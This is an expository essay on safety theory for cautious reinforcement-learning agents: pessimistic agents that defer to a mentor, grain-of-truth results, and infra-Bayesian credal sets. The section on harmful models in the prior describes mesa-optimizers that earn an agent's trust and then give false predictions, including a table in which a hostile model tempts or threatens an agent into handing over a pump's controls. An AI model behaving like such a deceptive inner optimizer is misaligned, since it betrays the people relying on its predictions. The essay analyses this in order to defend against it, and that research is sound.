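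An approximate posterior can also damage the agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to notice. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* gives margins of error within which an agent's decisions to defer to a mentor stay the same, and a counterexample in which the agent keeps those decisions but does not keep its avoidance of events. A designer who checked only that the approximate agent asks for help at the right times could therefore miss that the safety guarantee had been lost.

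A larger class also contains more baseless fears like the one about Tuesday ferries. Bengio and colleagues note that such theories can fit an arbitrarily large dataset, and they leave open how much this would hamper an agent. Consider the event "somebody takes any action at step 1,000,000". The test for this event is short, so a very pessimistic agent may have the copy in its plausible set. If so, every plan is worth 0 at that step, and the agent defers. The mentor presses *normal*, the pump yields 0.5, and the agent drops the copy.

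Interruptions like this can continue for a very long time. Cohen and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on KL regularization, prove that simple unprecedented events keep arriving: the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. An example is "a certain short program halts after exactly t steps", which is easy to check at step t, although no general method can predict how long a short program will run. At any fixed β, only finitely many copies have enough prior weight to matter, so these interruptions eventually stop, but no computable function of β gives a time by which they must have stopped.

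### When the true world is missing

Bengio and colleagues note that even if the class does not contain the true environment, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth, measured by relative entropy, when observations are independent draws from one distribution. But these models can be badly wrong about the situations that matter most.

Suppose one day in ten is frosty. The pipe has a 1% chance of bursting on a frosty day and no chance on any other day, and a crew repairs any burst overnight. Each model in the class assumes a constant daily risk of 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The overall rate is 0.1%, so the model with that rate fits best, and with enough data its weight passes any β below 1. The agent then underestimates the danger on frosty days by a factor of ten. Raising β does not correct this in the long run, because the class contains no model in which the risk depends on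 frost.

The safety theorem can tolerate some errors, however. Suppose the class contains a model ν that never gives any history less than 1/K of the probability that the true world gives it, and suppose the class also contains ν's copy for E. Cohen and Hutter's martingale argument still works, because the ratio of the agent's average prediction to the true probability cannot rise in expectation, whether or not the true world is in the class. The bound becomes

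$$1-\frac{K(1-\beta)}{w(\nu_E)}.$$

With K = 10, 1 − β has to be ten times smaller than it would be if ν were exactly right. But K has to hold over the agent's entire life. If ν underestimates the probability of what actually happens by 1% at every step, K reaches about 23,000 after 1,000 steps and keeps growing. An approximate model is good enough for this argument only if its errors shrink fast enough to keep their total effect bounded.

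A different failure occurs if the class contains the true world but no model can test for the event within the limits. The agent may still have some indirect protection. Suppose predicting a burst takes too much computation, but every burst requires a pressure above 6 bar, which is easy to check. The class can then contain the copy for "an action raises the pressure above 6 bar". While that broader event remains unprecedented, avoiding it also prevents bursts. This protection ends once the mentor has safely used 7 bar, and the agent may then cause the first burst.

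Some harms do not correspond to an event. An event is a set of histories, so two situations with the same history are either both in it or both outside it. If the agent has no sensor on a reservoir, no test of the agent's history can separate the cases where the water is poisoned from those where it isn't. The designer can at most define an event such as "the history makes poisoning likely".

### Agents that model other agents

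The true world may also be missing from the class because it contains an agent as powerful as the one trying to model it. For example, two towns might draw water from the same river, each with an agent running its pump. Each agent's world-models must predict how much water the other agent will take. If the first agent considers every model that runs within some time limit, computing its own decisions probably takes longer than that limit. A second agent built the same way would then be too slow to appear in the first agent's class. Raising the limit doesn't help if the second agent's limit rises with it.

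Kalai and Lehrer posed a version of this difficulty in 1993. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the policies the other agents follow. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who hold beliefs about that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the problem. In this game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain in a single round by defecting. One class of policies contains those that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on, as well as the policy that never defects first. Whatever prior a player has over these policies, its best response is also one of them, so the class has a grain of truth. Adding tit-for-tat,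 which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property because the best response may then lie outside the class.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could ask which of its two outputs, 0 or 1, is more likely and then produce the other one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle says 0 or 1 with equal chance, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold any answer is acceptable.

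Leike and colleagues show that programs with access to such an oracle form a class that contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents with a wide range of priors over that class. For the two towns, this means that an agent that uses the class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

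Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Its convergence results were for agents that use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a model at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. Kalai and Lehrer had asked about agents that maximize expected reward under their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing formulation and proof. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. This matters when the agent affects the world through more than its chosen actions. For example, if the agent's computer shares a power supply with the pump, long calculations lower the water pressure, so an accurate world-model has to predict the agent's own thinking.

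These solutions only partly fit the pessimistic agent. Closure is easy, since a program with an oracle can simulate the true world and run any test that such programs can perform. But the oracle is not computable. An algorithm can only produce guesses that approach its answers, with no way to tell how close they are, so the designer gives up the time limits that made the earlier class computable. The theorems also concern agents that average over their models or sample from them, whereas a pessimistic agent ranks its models and takes a minimum. Someone would still have to prove that its policy belongs to the class.

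A grain of truth does not remove the conflict between exploring and avoiding traps. Leike and colleagues reach optimal behaviour in unknown worlds only with Thompson sampling, which explores enough to learn about the whole class of world-models, presumably including the effects of disasters such as a burst pipe.

### Harmful models in the prior

A class broad enough to contain the true world and all these copies also contains models that nobody would want the agent to follow. Some programs simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might work out that an agent is using their world to make predictions. The inhabitants could predict accurately for years to gain the agent's trust, then give false predictions when that would make the agent do what they want. Researchers call a program like this a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer that arises inside a learned or selected model.

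A model that, like $\mu_E$, matches the true world until E and then changes loses no weight relative to the true model before E happens, so accurate predictions alone would not expose it. Cohen and colleagues use this fact in the KL paper to show a weakness in agents that stay close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy. After an unprecedented event, the imitation still gives some weight to models in which the trusted policy starts pursuing a different goal. An agent can then pursue that goal nearly as well as possible for a penalty whose limit depends on the complexity of the event and the goal. More data on ordinary behaviour does not remove this weakness.

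Whether taking a minimum helps depends on whether the harmful model predicts high reward for a harmful plan or low reward for the alternatives. Suppose a benign model has weight 0.8 and a harmful model has weight 0.2. The harmful model's forecasts favour a plan to hand over the pump's controls.

| | Honest model | Harmful model | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Temptation:* ordinary service | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
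| *Temptation:* handover | 0.65 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| *Threat:* ordinary service | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| *Threat:* handover | 0.30 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Taking a minimum makes a harmful model less able to tempt an agent but more able to threaten it. An agent that averages gives in to the temptation, while a pessimistic agent with both models in its set does not, because one model's high forecast cannot raise the worst case above the honest model's forecast. The threat does not change the averaging agent's decision, because the harmful model has only a 20% share, but it does determine the pessimistic agent's decision.

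An agent with a moderately high β can do worse than one with a low β. Suppose the handover is unprecedented and its copy $\mu_E$ has weight one in a million, taken from the honest model's share. If β is below about 0.8, the threatened agent ignores the harmful model and continues ordinary service. If β is between about 0.8 and 0.999999, it hands over the controls. If β is at least 0.999999, $\mu_E$ enters the set and the agent defers, as it can when it faces the intruder at the keyboard.

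Observation can refute a model that falsely predicts a loss from ordinary service. If the agent defers and the mentor continues ordinary service, a reward of 0.7 refutes a model that predicted 0. A prediction of loss in the distant future can't be tested so soon, but discounting weakens its effect. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, predicting that all reward will end after a year takes only about 2.5% off the value of ordinary service. The false predictions with the most effect are therefore about the near future, which the agent can soon test.

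Imitation leaves less room for threats. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post introducing the imitation paper by Cohen and colleagues, claims that the design limits what mesa-optimizers could do. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. If a harmful model assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator handing over the controls, and the true model assigns 0, the imitator hands them over with probability 0. A harmful model can cause needless requests for help, but it cannot raise the probability of an action above the true model's value, provided that the true model is in the set. The post does not claim that eliminating mesa-optimizers in practice will be easy.

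Later that year, abramdemski (2021) objected in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* to the habit of answering each story about a harmful optimizer separately, arguing that the stories only illustrate the problem and that safety requires a robust argument that catastrophe is very unlikely. Cohen and Hutter's theorem has this form. Its proof does not distinguish between honest and harmful models, so within its usual limits the theorem applies even if the rest of the plausible set is hostile.

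The discussion under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* also includes a problem that no choice among models can solve. To make a good decision, a predictor needs to know what a hostile agent called Dr Nefarious will do. Dr Nefarious can influence the predictor's user by choosing how to behave, unless the prediction is uninformative, in which case the user doesn't learn what they needed to know. If such a person really will burst the pipe unless the agent hands over the controls, the true model contains that threat. A pessimistic agent with the true model in its set cannot give ordinary service a higher value than it has under that model, so pessimism does not help the agent resist.

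## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

If the true world is too complicated for any model in the class, a designer can enlarge the class or use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In the frost example, every model was false because it assumed a constant daily risk of a burst. The statement "the risk of a burst is at most 1% on any day" is true of that world, even though it does not mention frost. An agent that assumes the full 1% risk every day will overestimate the danger on mild days but won't underestimate it on frosty ones.

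Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that uses hypotheses of this kind. Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, who also wrote the 2025 paper on robust decision-making, set out its basic ideas in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the distribution that the world follows. The agent values a plan by its lowest expected reward over the set, so if the hypothesis is true, the agent does at least that well on average, and better if the true distribution is more favorable than the worst case.

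### When only every second bit is predictable

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others can be anything. If the even-numbered bits are the predictable ones, the credal set contains every distribution under which all of them are certain to be 0. In some of these distributions, the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, and in others they follow a rule that no computer program could reproduce.

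We can add rewards to see how an agent would use this hypothesis. Before each bit, the agent guesses 0, guesses 1 or passes. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0 and passing earns 0.6. On even-numbered bits, guessing 0 always earns 1. On odd-numbered bits, either guess might be wrong every time, and choosing a guess by tossing a fair coin has an expected reward of only 0.5, so the agent passes. This guarantees an average reward of 0.8 per bit.

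A Bayesian agent could instead put a prior over the distributions in the set and average them into a single distribution, which assigns a definite probability to every odd-numbered bit. Suppose this average treats the odd-numbered bits as tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and 7,000 of the first 10,000 were 1. The agent then gives the next one about a 70% chance of being 1, so it guesses 1. The table shows the average reward per bit over the next 200 bits.

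| The next 100 odd-numbered bits | Agent using the average | Agent using the credal set |
|---|---|---|
| 70% are 1, as before | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| All are 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

More data doesn't always fix this problem. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) considers a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 tosses, a forecaster who assumes a coin of unknown bias gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. The forecaster makes the same kind of error at the end of every later run, and each run is twice as long as the one before.

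Kosoy attributes the difficulty to limits on computation. An agent can only work with distributions simple enough for it to compute, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is that simple. A credal set can include distributions the agent could never compute, because the agent only needs to know the constraint they all satisfy.

The constraint still has to be strong enough to be useful. "Anything can happen" is true of every world, but it guarantees no more reward than passing does. An agent can therefore start with many credal sets and a prior over them. One of them might require each odd-numbered bit to be 1 with probability at least 0.7, regardless of the earlier bits. If this is true, the agent can learn to rely on it and earn 0.85.

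### A set of models and a set inside a model

Cohen and Hutter's plausible set also contains several descriptions of the world, but each is complete. The set represents the agent's uncertainty about which description is true, and evidence can reduce that uncertainty. In the bit example, suppose the complete models are coins whose biases lie on a fine grid. After 10,000 odd-numbered bits, an agent with β = 0.9999 would keep only biases between about 0.68 and 0.72. Its worst case for guessing 1 is about 0.68, so it guesses 1 and loses as much as the Bayesian agent if the bits turn to 0.

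A credal set inside a hypothesis represents what the hypothesis leaves open. Observing another million bits can make the agent more confident that the even-numbered bits are always 0, but the hypothesis still allows the next odd-numbered bit to be either 0 or 1.

An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over credal sets takes the worst case within each set and then averages the results, weighted by the prior, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the worst case across models. The infra-Bayesian agent can therefore accept a plan that is disastrous under one set if the prior gives that set little weight.

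A designer can prevent this by merging several hypotheses into one unweighted set. The agent then takes every possibility in the set fully into account, however unlikely it seems. This suits Knightian uncertainty, where there are no good grounds for assigning probabilities. But no setting like β excludes far-fetched possibilities, so the designer has to leave them out by hand.

Gelb's betting example shows when it makes sense not to assign probabilities. An agent faces two yes-or-no questions and gives each answer a probability of one half. An opponent called Omega, who can predict the agent's answers, chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The agent has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, so three times in four Omega can choose one it will get wrong. The agent therefore loses 47.5 cents per bet on average, although the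 bet looks favourable. An agent whose credal set leaves Omega's choice open refuses to bet. If Omega in fact chooses at random, the agent that refuses misses an average gain of 5 cents per bet.

### Keeping to a plan when news arrives

In the urn example, the agent planned to bet on blue if the ball was not green, then switched to red when it learned that the ball was not green. Diffractor and Vanessa avoid such reversals by having the agent keep track of the reward it would have earned in the cases that the news has ruled out. Each distribution in the set gets a scale λ, which shrinks more the less likely the news was under that distribution, and an offset b, which stores the reward from the excluded cases. Under each distribution, a plan's value is λ times its expected reward from here on, plus b. The agent judges the plan by its lowest value over the set.

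With the urn, the agent wins automatically if the ball is green. After learning that it is not green, the agent calculates as follows.

| | All 60 are green | All 60 are blue | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale λ | 1/3 | 1 | |
| Offset b | 2/3 | 0 | |
| Bet on blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bet on red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent keeps its bet on blue, which requires it to credit the all-green model with a win that the agent knows did not happen. This makes its choice agree with the plan it made before the ball was drawn, though it may seem strange afterward.

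### Regret measured against a guarantee

A true hypothesis helps only if the agent can find out that it is true and then earn the reward it guarantees. Appel and Kosoy study when this is possible for an agent that plays T rounds. In each round, the agent chooses an action, receives an observation and calculates a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over observations. The model is true if, after every possible history, the observation follows some distribution in the set for the chosen action. That distribution can change from round to round, including in response to the agent's past actions.

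Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward of action a under M. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best of these guarantees:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T)=\max_{\theta}\left(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[r_1+\dots+r_T\right]\right),$$

where θ ranges over all worlds that obey M. In the bit game, we can treat each pair of bits as a round and its average reward as the reward for the round. The guarantee is then 0.8, so an agent that averages 0.78 over 1,000 rounds has lost 20 relative to the guarantee, even if a cleverer agent could have averaged 0.85. If several models in the class are true, an agent with low regret on all of them earns about as much as the highest of their guarantees, or more.

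Research on adversarial worlds more often compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that benchmark because, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret measured against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

Their algorithm forecasts the outcome of each action and chooses actions that either earn well or help it tell the models apart. It drops a model if its forecasts stray too far from that model in total, but it never changes the credal sets inside the models that remain. For every true model in the class,

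$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T)\le 2T\,D(\varepsilon)+U+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{B/T}.$$

Here B bounds the total squared distance between the forecasts and the true model's credal sets, and U bounds the forecasts' total overestimate of the reward. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. D(ε) measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up because it cannot distinguish models within about ε of its forecast.

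The limit on overestimates is necessary because a forecast can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. Suppose the model implies that some action has an average reward of at least 0.7. If the action actually averages 0.8 and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast is consistent with the model, but it may lead the agent to prefer this action to a better one.

Average regret goes to zero if B and U grow more slowly than T by a factor of some power of T, δ shrinks as a power of T, and D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret on the whole class below $T^q$ for any q less than 1.

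For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy obtain suitable forecasts from a kind of prediction market. Each model has a bettor that profits when the market's forecast falls outside the model's credal sets. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept falling outside a true model's credal sets, that model's bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. A separate pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward.

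With N models, B is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$ and U is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. For example, suppose N is 1,000 and D(ε) equals ε. The bound is then about 1,370 after 10,000 rounds with δ = 0.01 (0.14 per round), and about 15,000 after a million rounds with δ = 0.001 (0.015 per round).

Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to robust Markov decision processes. They imagine a household robot that can predict its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but can describe the people around it only by a set of possibilities. The agent plays T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Appel and Kosoy assume that the model allows at least one way for the world to behave in which no policy can expect more than 1 in remaining reward from any point in the episode. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on regret is

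$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, this bound falls below 1 per episode only after 200,000 episodes, ignoring the omitted factors. Until then it gives no information, because the guarantee itself is at most 1. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

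Credal sets can also reduce the number of states a model needs. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the overview of Gelb's series of posts, describes merging detailed states into coarser ones while keeping a performance guarantee for the detailed world. For example, a designer could replace a thousand degrees of corrosion with one state, "intact", in which the burst risk can be anywhere from 0 to 1%. The guarantee may be lower, however, because the agent must always allow for the most corroded pipe.

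### Two small experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandit problems.

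In one experiment, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the odds of two arms at every step. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm has paid better for a long time, because an adversary could be using those payments to lure it into switching.

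Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme combination of odds. Some of these Bayesian agents always pull the first arm. Their regret, measured against the better arm at each step, can range from 0 to 0.5 per step, while the infra-Bayesian agent's can range from 0 to 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed odds would also choose the second arm, so the experiment mostly shows the danger of a bad prior. The simulated curves come from a single run for each agent.

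The title's claim about robustness needs care because the agent maximizes its worst-case reward rather than minimizing its worst-case regret. An agent that pulled the second arm with probability 0.625 and the first arm otherwise would have an expected regret of at most about 0.19 per step, well below 0.3, but its guaranteed average reward would be lower, at about 0.36.

The other experiment lets the agent learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes gives −1000 instead. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, but it uses ordinary probabilities to learn which arm gives the reward of 1 more often. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the action with the highest expected reward.

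| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. One such pull then lowers expected reward by 9.6, which is the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in the mostly risky setting. The agent has to pull an arm before it knows which one is dangerous, and it usually learns quickly. In the mostly safe setting, it pulls the worse arm almost every time, and its median loss is nearly 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs does just as well in risky worlds, so the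 infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage only when the Bayesian agent's prior greatly underestimates the risk.

Aryal and colleagues call this problem a "trap bandit", but it contains no trap in the sense used so far, because after a reward of −1000 the agent pulls again under the same conditions. The designer also included risky worlds in the agent's hypotheses, so its hypotheses already cover the possible catastrophe.

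### Traps and first-time events

Neither the 2025 bounds nor the 2026 experiments limit the chance that the agent causes an event for the first time. Regret measures lost reward, so it doesn't include harm that leaves the reward unchanged, such as poisoned water. Even a harm that reduces the reward to zero adds at most 1 to the regret in a single round of Appel and Kosoy's setting. The bound of 15,000 over a million rounds is therefore compatible with thousands of disasters, if the world recovers after each one.

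If the world does not recover, the benchmark can fall to 0. Suppose the pump's pipe is weak and each press of a button is one round. A true model has to hold after every possible history, including those in which somebody has already pressed *boost*. After that, *normal* gives a reward of 0, so every true model must allow *normal* to give 0. *Boost* also gives 0, so the best guarantee is 0. An agent that bursts the pipe in the first round therefore has no regret.

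If the pipe is sound, however, a model in which *boost* always gives a reward of 1 is true, and low regret against that model requires the agent to press *boost* in nearly every round. An agent whose algorithm achieves low regret on a class containing this model therefore has a reason to try *boost*, and the regret bound does not penalize it if the pipe turns out to be weak. Treating each day as an episode solves this problem only if somebody repairs the pipe overnight.

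The wider infra-Bayesian framework allows hypotheses about whole histories, so it can represent a permanent burst. If a single credal set contains both the sound-pipe and weak-pipe worlds, *boost* has a worst case of 0 and the agent presses *normal*. But if the agent gives this set a weight of 0.1 and a separate sound-pipe hypothesis 0.9, the weighted average value is 0.9 for pressing *boost* forever and 0.5 for pressing *normal* forever, so the agent presses *boost*. The credal set protects the pipe only if the designer has thought of the burst and has not given too much weight to hypotheses that rule it out.

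Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not depend on such foresight, because the model class already contains a copy of the true world that stops giving reward. Appel and Kosoy's models cannot represent such a copy across rounds, because each assigns the same credal sets in every round. Hypotheses about whole histories could represent it, so a similar theorem for partial descriptions may be possible. The agent would have to take the worst case across hypotheses as well as within them, and the proof would need a limit on how often a true hypothesis loses most of its weight.

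## When the agent asks a mentor, and what it earns

The pessimistic agent rarely explores, so it has to learn about untried actions mostly from its mentor. It never learns about better options if it asks too seldom, but asking too often saves the mentor little work. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent decides when to ask through a partly random comparison between what the mentor might earn and what the agent can count on earning by itself.

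### The rule for asking

Besides its world-models, the agent keeps a countable class of mentor-models, each of which is a policy the mentor might be following. It weighs them by Bayes' rule, but updates the weights only when the mentor has chosen an action. At each timestep, the agent then takes these steps:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight.
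2. It calculates X, the expected discounted reward of following that mentor-model from now on if that world-model is true.
3. It calculates Y, the pessimistic value of its own best plan.
4. It draws a random number Z, which is always positive but can be arbitrarily small. For example, Z could be uniform between 0 and 2.
5. It defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Suppose the pump has run for three *normal* steps that gave a reward of 0.5, and β = 0.99. The mentor has not acted yet, and the agent assigns a 90% chance to the mentor always pressing *normal* and a 10% chance to the mentor always pressing *boost*. All three world-models are in the plausible set, so Y is 0.25, the value of *normal* if the pump is worn.

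| World-model and mentor-model drawn | Chance of this draw | X | Chance of then asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or weak pipe, mentor presses *normal* | 0.873 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Sound pipe, mentor presses *boost* | 0.061 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Weak pipe, mentor presses *boost* | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn pump, either mentor | 0.030 | 0.25 | 0 |

Overall, the agent has about a 13% probability of asking. If it presses *normal* twice more and gets 0.5 each time, the worn-pump model drops out of the set and Y rises to 0.5. The agent then asks only if it draws both the sound pipe and the boosting mentor, and the probability falls to about 1.6%.

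The agent judges the mentor less pessimistically than its own plans, because X comes from a model drawn according to its weight, while Y comes from the worst model in the set. This makes little difference in familiar situations, where the models mostly agree, but in unfamiliar ones their disagreement lowers Y and usually leaves X higher. The agent therefore tends to ask in new situations, even without a separate test for novelty. It is less likely to ask if it expects the mentor to do badly there too.

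The noise Z has to meet three conditions. It must never be 0, or the agent might keep asking forever for negligible gains. It must also be able to fall arbitrarily close to 0. If it never fell below 0.1, for example, the agent could earn 0.1 less than the mentor forever without asking. Finally, Z must sometimes exceed 1. Since no value is above 1, this gives the agent some chance of acting for itself whenever Y is positive. With Z uniform between 0 and 2, that chance is at least one half.

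### When every plan is worth zero

Cohen and Hutter call the case Y = 0 the zero condition. The safety theorem depends on the agent deferring to a mentor in this case, because an agent whose plans are all worth 0 has no reason to avoid the ones that cause an unprecedented event. But this rule could make the agent defer forever. Suppose the pipe has burst and the true reward is 0 from then on. Once the agent's plausible models include the truth, every plan is worth 0, and the agent keeps handing control to a mentor who cannot raise the reward either.

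To rule this out, Cohen and Hutter assume that rewards in the true world never fall below some positive number. The agent does not know this and still considers a reward of 0 possible. A designer could guarantee this minimum by rescaling, for example by replacing each reward r with 0.01 + 0.99r. A town without water then yields a reward of 0.01, and a reward of exactly 0 occurs only in worlds that the agent imagines.

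With this floor, the agent learns something each time the zero condition forces it to ask. A plan has a pessimistic value of 0 only if some plausible model assigns probability 1 to zero reward from the plan's first action onwards. Under the zero condition, every plan has such a model, so whatever action the mentor takes, at least one plausible model assigned probability 1 to that action yielding 0. The positive reward refutes that model.

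Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the zero condition holds only finitely often. The plausible models' predictions about what follows from the agent's actual behaviour, including the mentor's turns, converge to the truth, and the true value of that behaviour never falls below the floor. This proof leaves a small gap, because actual behaviour can be random while the zero condition concerns deterministic plans. But if there are m possible actions, at least one has a probability of 1/m or more, so the models must also eventually assign that action a positive value, which closes the gap.

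### Matching the mentor

The main performance result compares the agent's own plan with the mentor's policy. Write $V^{\beta}_t$ and $V^{m}_t$ for their values in the true world, starting from the agent's history at time t. For any β between 0 and 1, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{\beta}_t - V^{m}_t\right)\ge 0.$$

The agent's plan may fall short of the mentor's policy for a while, but the shortfall eventually becomes smaller than any fixed amount. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of asking goes to zero. Both results require realizability, and the mentor's real policy must also be among the mentor-models.

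Both values start from the agent's current history, so the result does not count earlier mistakes against the agent. If an agent with β = 0.6 bursts the weak pipe, a mentor who took over afterwards could not supply any water either, so the agent still counts as matching the mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore group this result with work that measures performance relative to earlier errors. Only the safety theorem limits the chance that the agent ends up in such a position by itself.

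The proof covers every pair of a world-model and a mentor-model whose posterior weights do not go to zero. The value of a pair is what the mentor-model's policy would earn if the world-model were true. Cohen and Hutter show that, in the long run, the actual value of the agent's plan is at least as high as the value of any such pair. Suppose instead that the value of some such pair exceeds the actual value of the agent's plan by at least 0.07 infinitely often.

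The agent's forecasts about its own plan become accurate, so Y approaches the plan's true value and the value the pair predicts exceeds Y by a clear margin. At each of these times, the agent has at least some fixed chance of drawing this pair and a small Z, and therefore asking the mentor. Since it keeps asking, the mentor-model can remain plausible only if it predicts the mentor's actions well at these times. The agent therefore sees what the mentor-model's policy leads to when the mentor acts, and the plausible models' predictions about that policy's next step converge.

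If the promised advantage came from the next step, the agent would already prefer a plan that begins with that step. The advantage must therefore come later. Repeating this argument pushes it further and further into the future, where discounting makes rewards worth less and less. But an advantage of at least 0.03 must remain after the proof's approximation errors. With γ = 0.99, all the rewards from 349 steps ahead onwards add less than 0.03, so no such advantage can exist.

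The true world and the mentor's real policy form a surviving pair, because with probability 1 the pair's weight never goes to zero. The agent must therefore at least match the mentor. The result about asking also follows, because a finite number of surviving pairs eventually hold almost all the weight, and none of them keeps predicting a value noticeably above Y. The gap between their predictions and Y shrinks, and since Z is always positive, the chance that Z fits within that gap goes to zero.

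The proof gives no bound on how long any of this takes. It needs the mentor to act many times in a row so that the models can agree about a long stretch of the mentor's policy. If the agent asks with probability one tenth at each step, the chance that it asks 349 times in a row is 1 in 10³⁴⁹. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but the only ones they know of for agents in general environments are on the error in predicting the consequences of the agent's own behaviour. Traps rule out general bounds on regret.

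The theorem doesn't bound the number of questions either. If the agent asks with probability 1/t at step t, it asks about 14 times on average in the first million steps. With probability $1/\sqrt{t}$, it asks about 2,000 times. In both cases the probability goes to zero, but the expected number of questions grows without limit. The theorem also allows the agent to ask at every one of the first billion steps.

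### A mentor who tosses a coin

The earlier example of the coin-tossing mentor shows that the agent can do better than its mentor. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor's policy is worth 0.75. The agent's plan is deterministic, so the agent has to reach that value with a definite sequence of heads and tails.

Suppose the agent picks tails, and from then on heads never takes the lead. The best sequence of this kind alternates tails, heads, tails, heads. With γ = 0.9 it is worth

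$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\approx 0.737,$$

which is too low, because the agent's value must come to at least 0.75 in the long run. After each choice of tails, heads must therefore take the lead within a fixed number of steps. For γ = 0.9 the proof gives 48 steps, which makes the long-run share of heads at least 1/2 + 1/96, or about 51%.

An observer who starts with even odds between a fair coin and one with this small bias would be 99% sure of the bias after about 21,000 choices. The argument works for every β, so a higher β can delay the difference but not remove it. Cohen and Hutter add that we might be glad of this, since heads is clearly the better choice. The proof establishes only the 51%, but an agent whose plausible models all had both rewards right would choose heads every time.

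### Whether such a cautious agent is useful

The coin is an easy case because the mentor keeps trying both options. It is less clear whether the agent would do much better than a human mentor at a complicated task. This question matters because an agent that only imitated the mentor should also reach the mentor's level.

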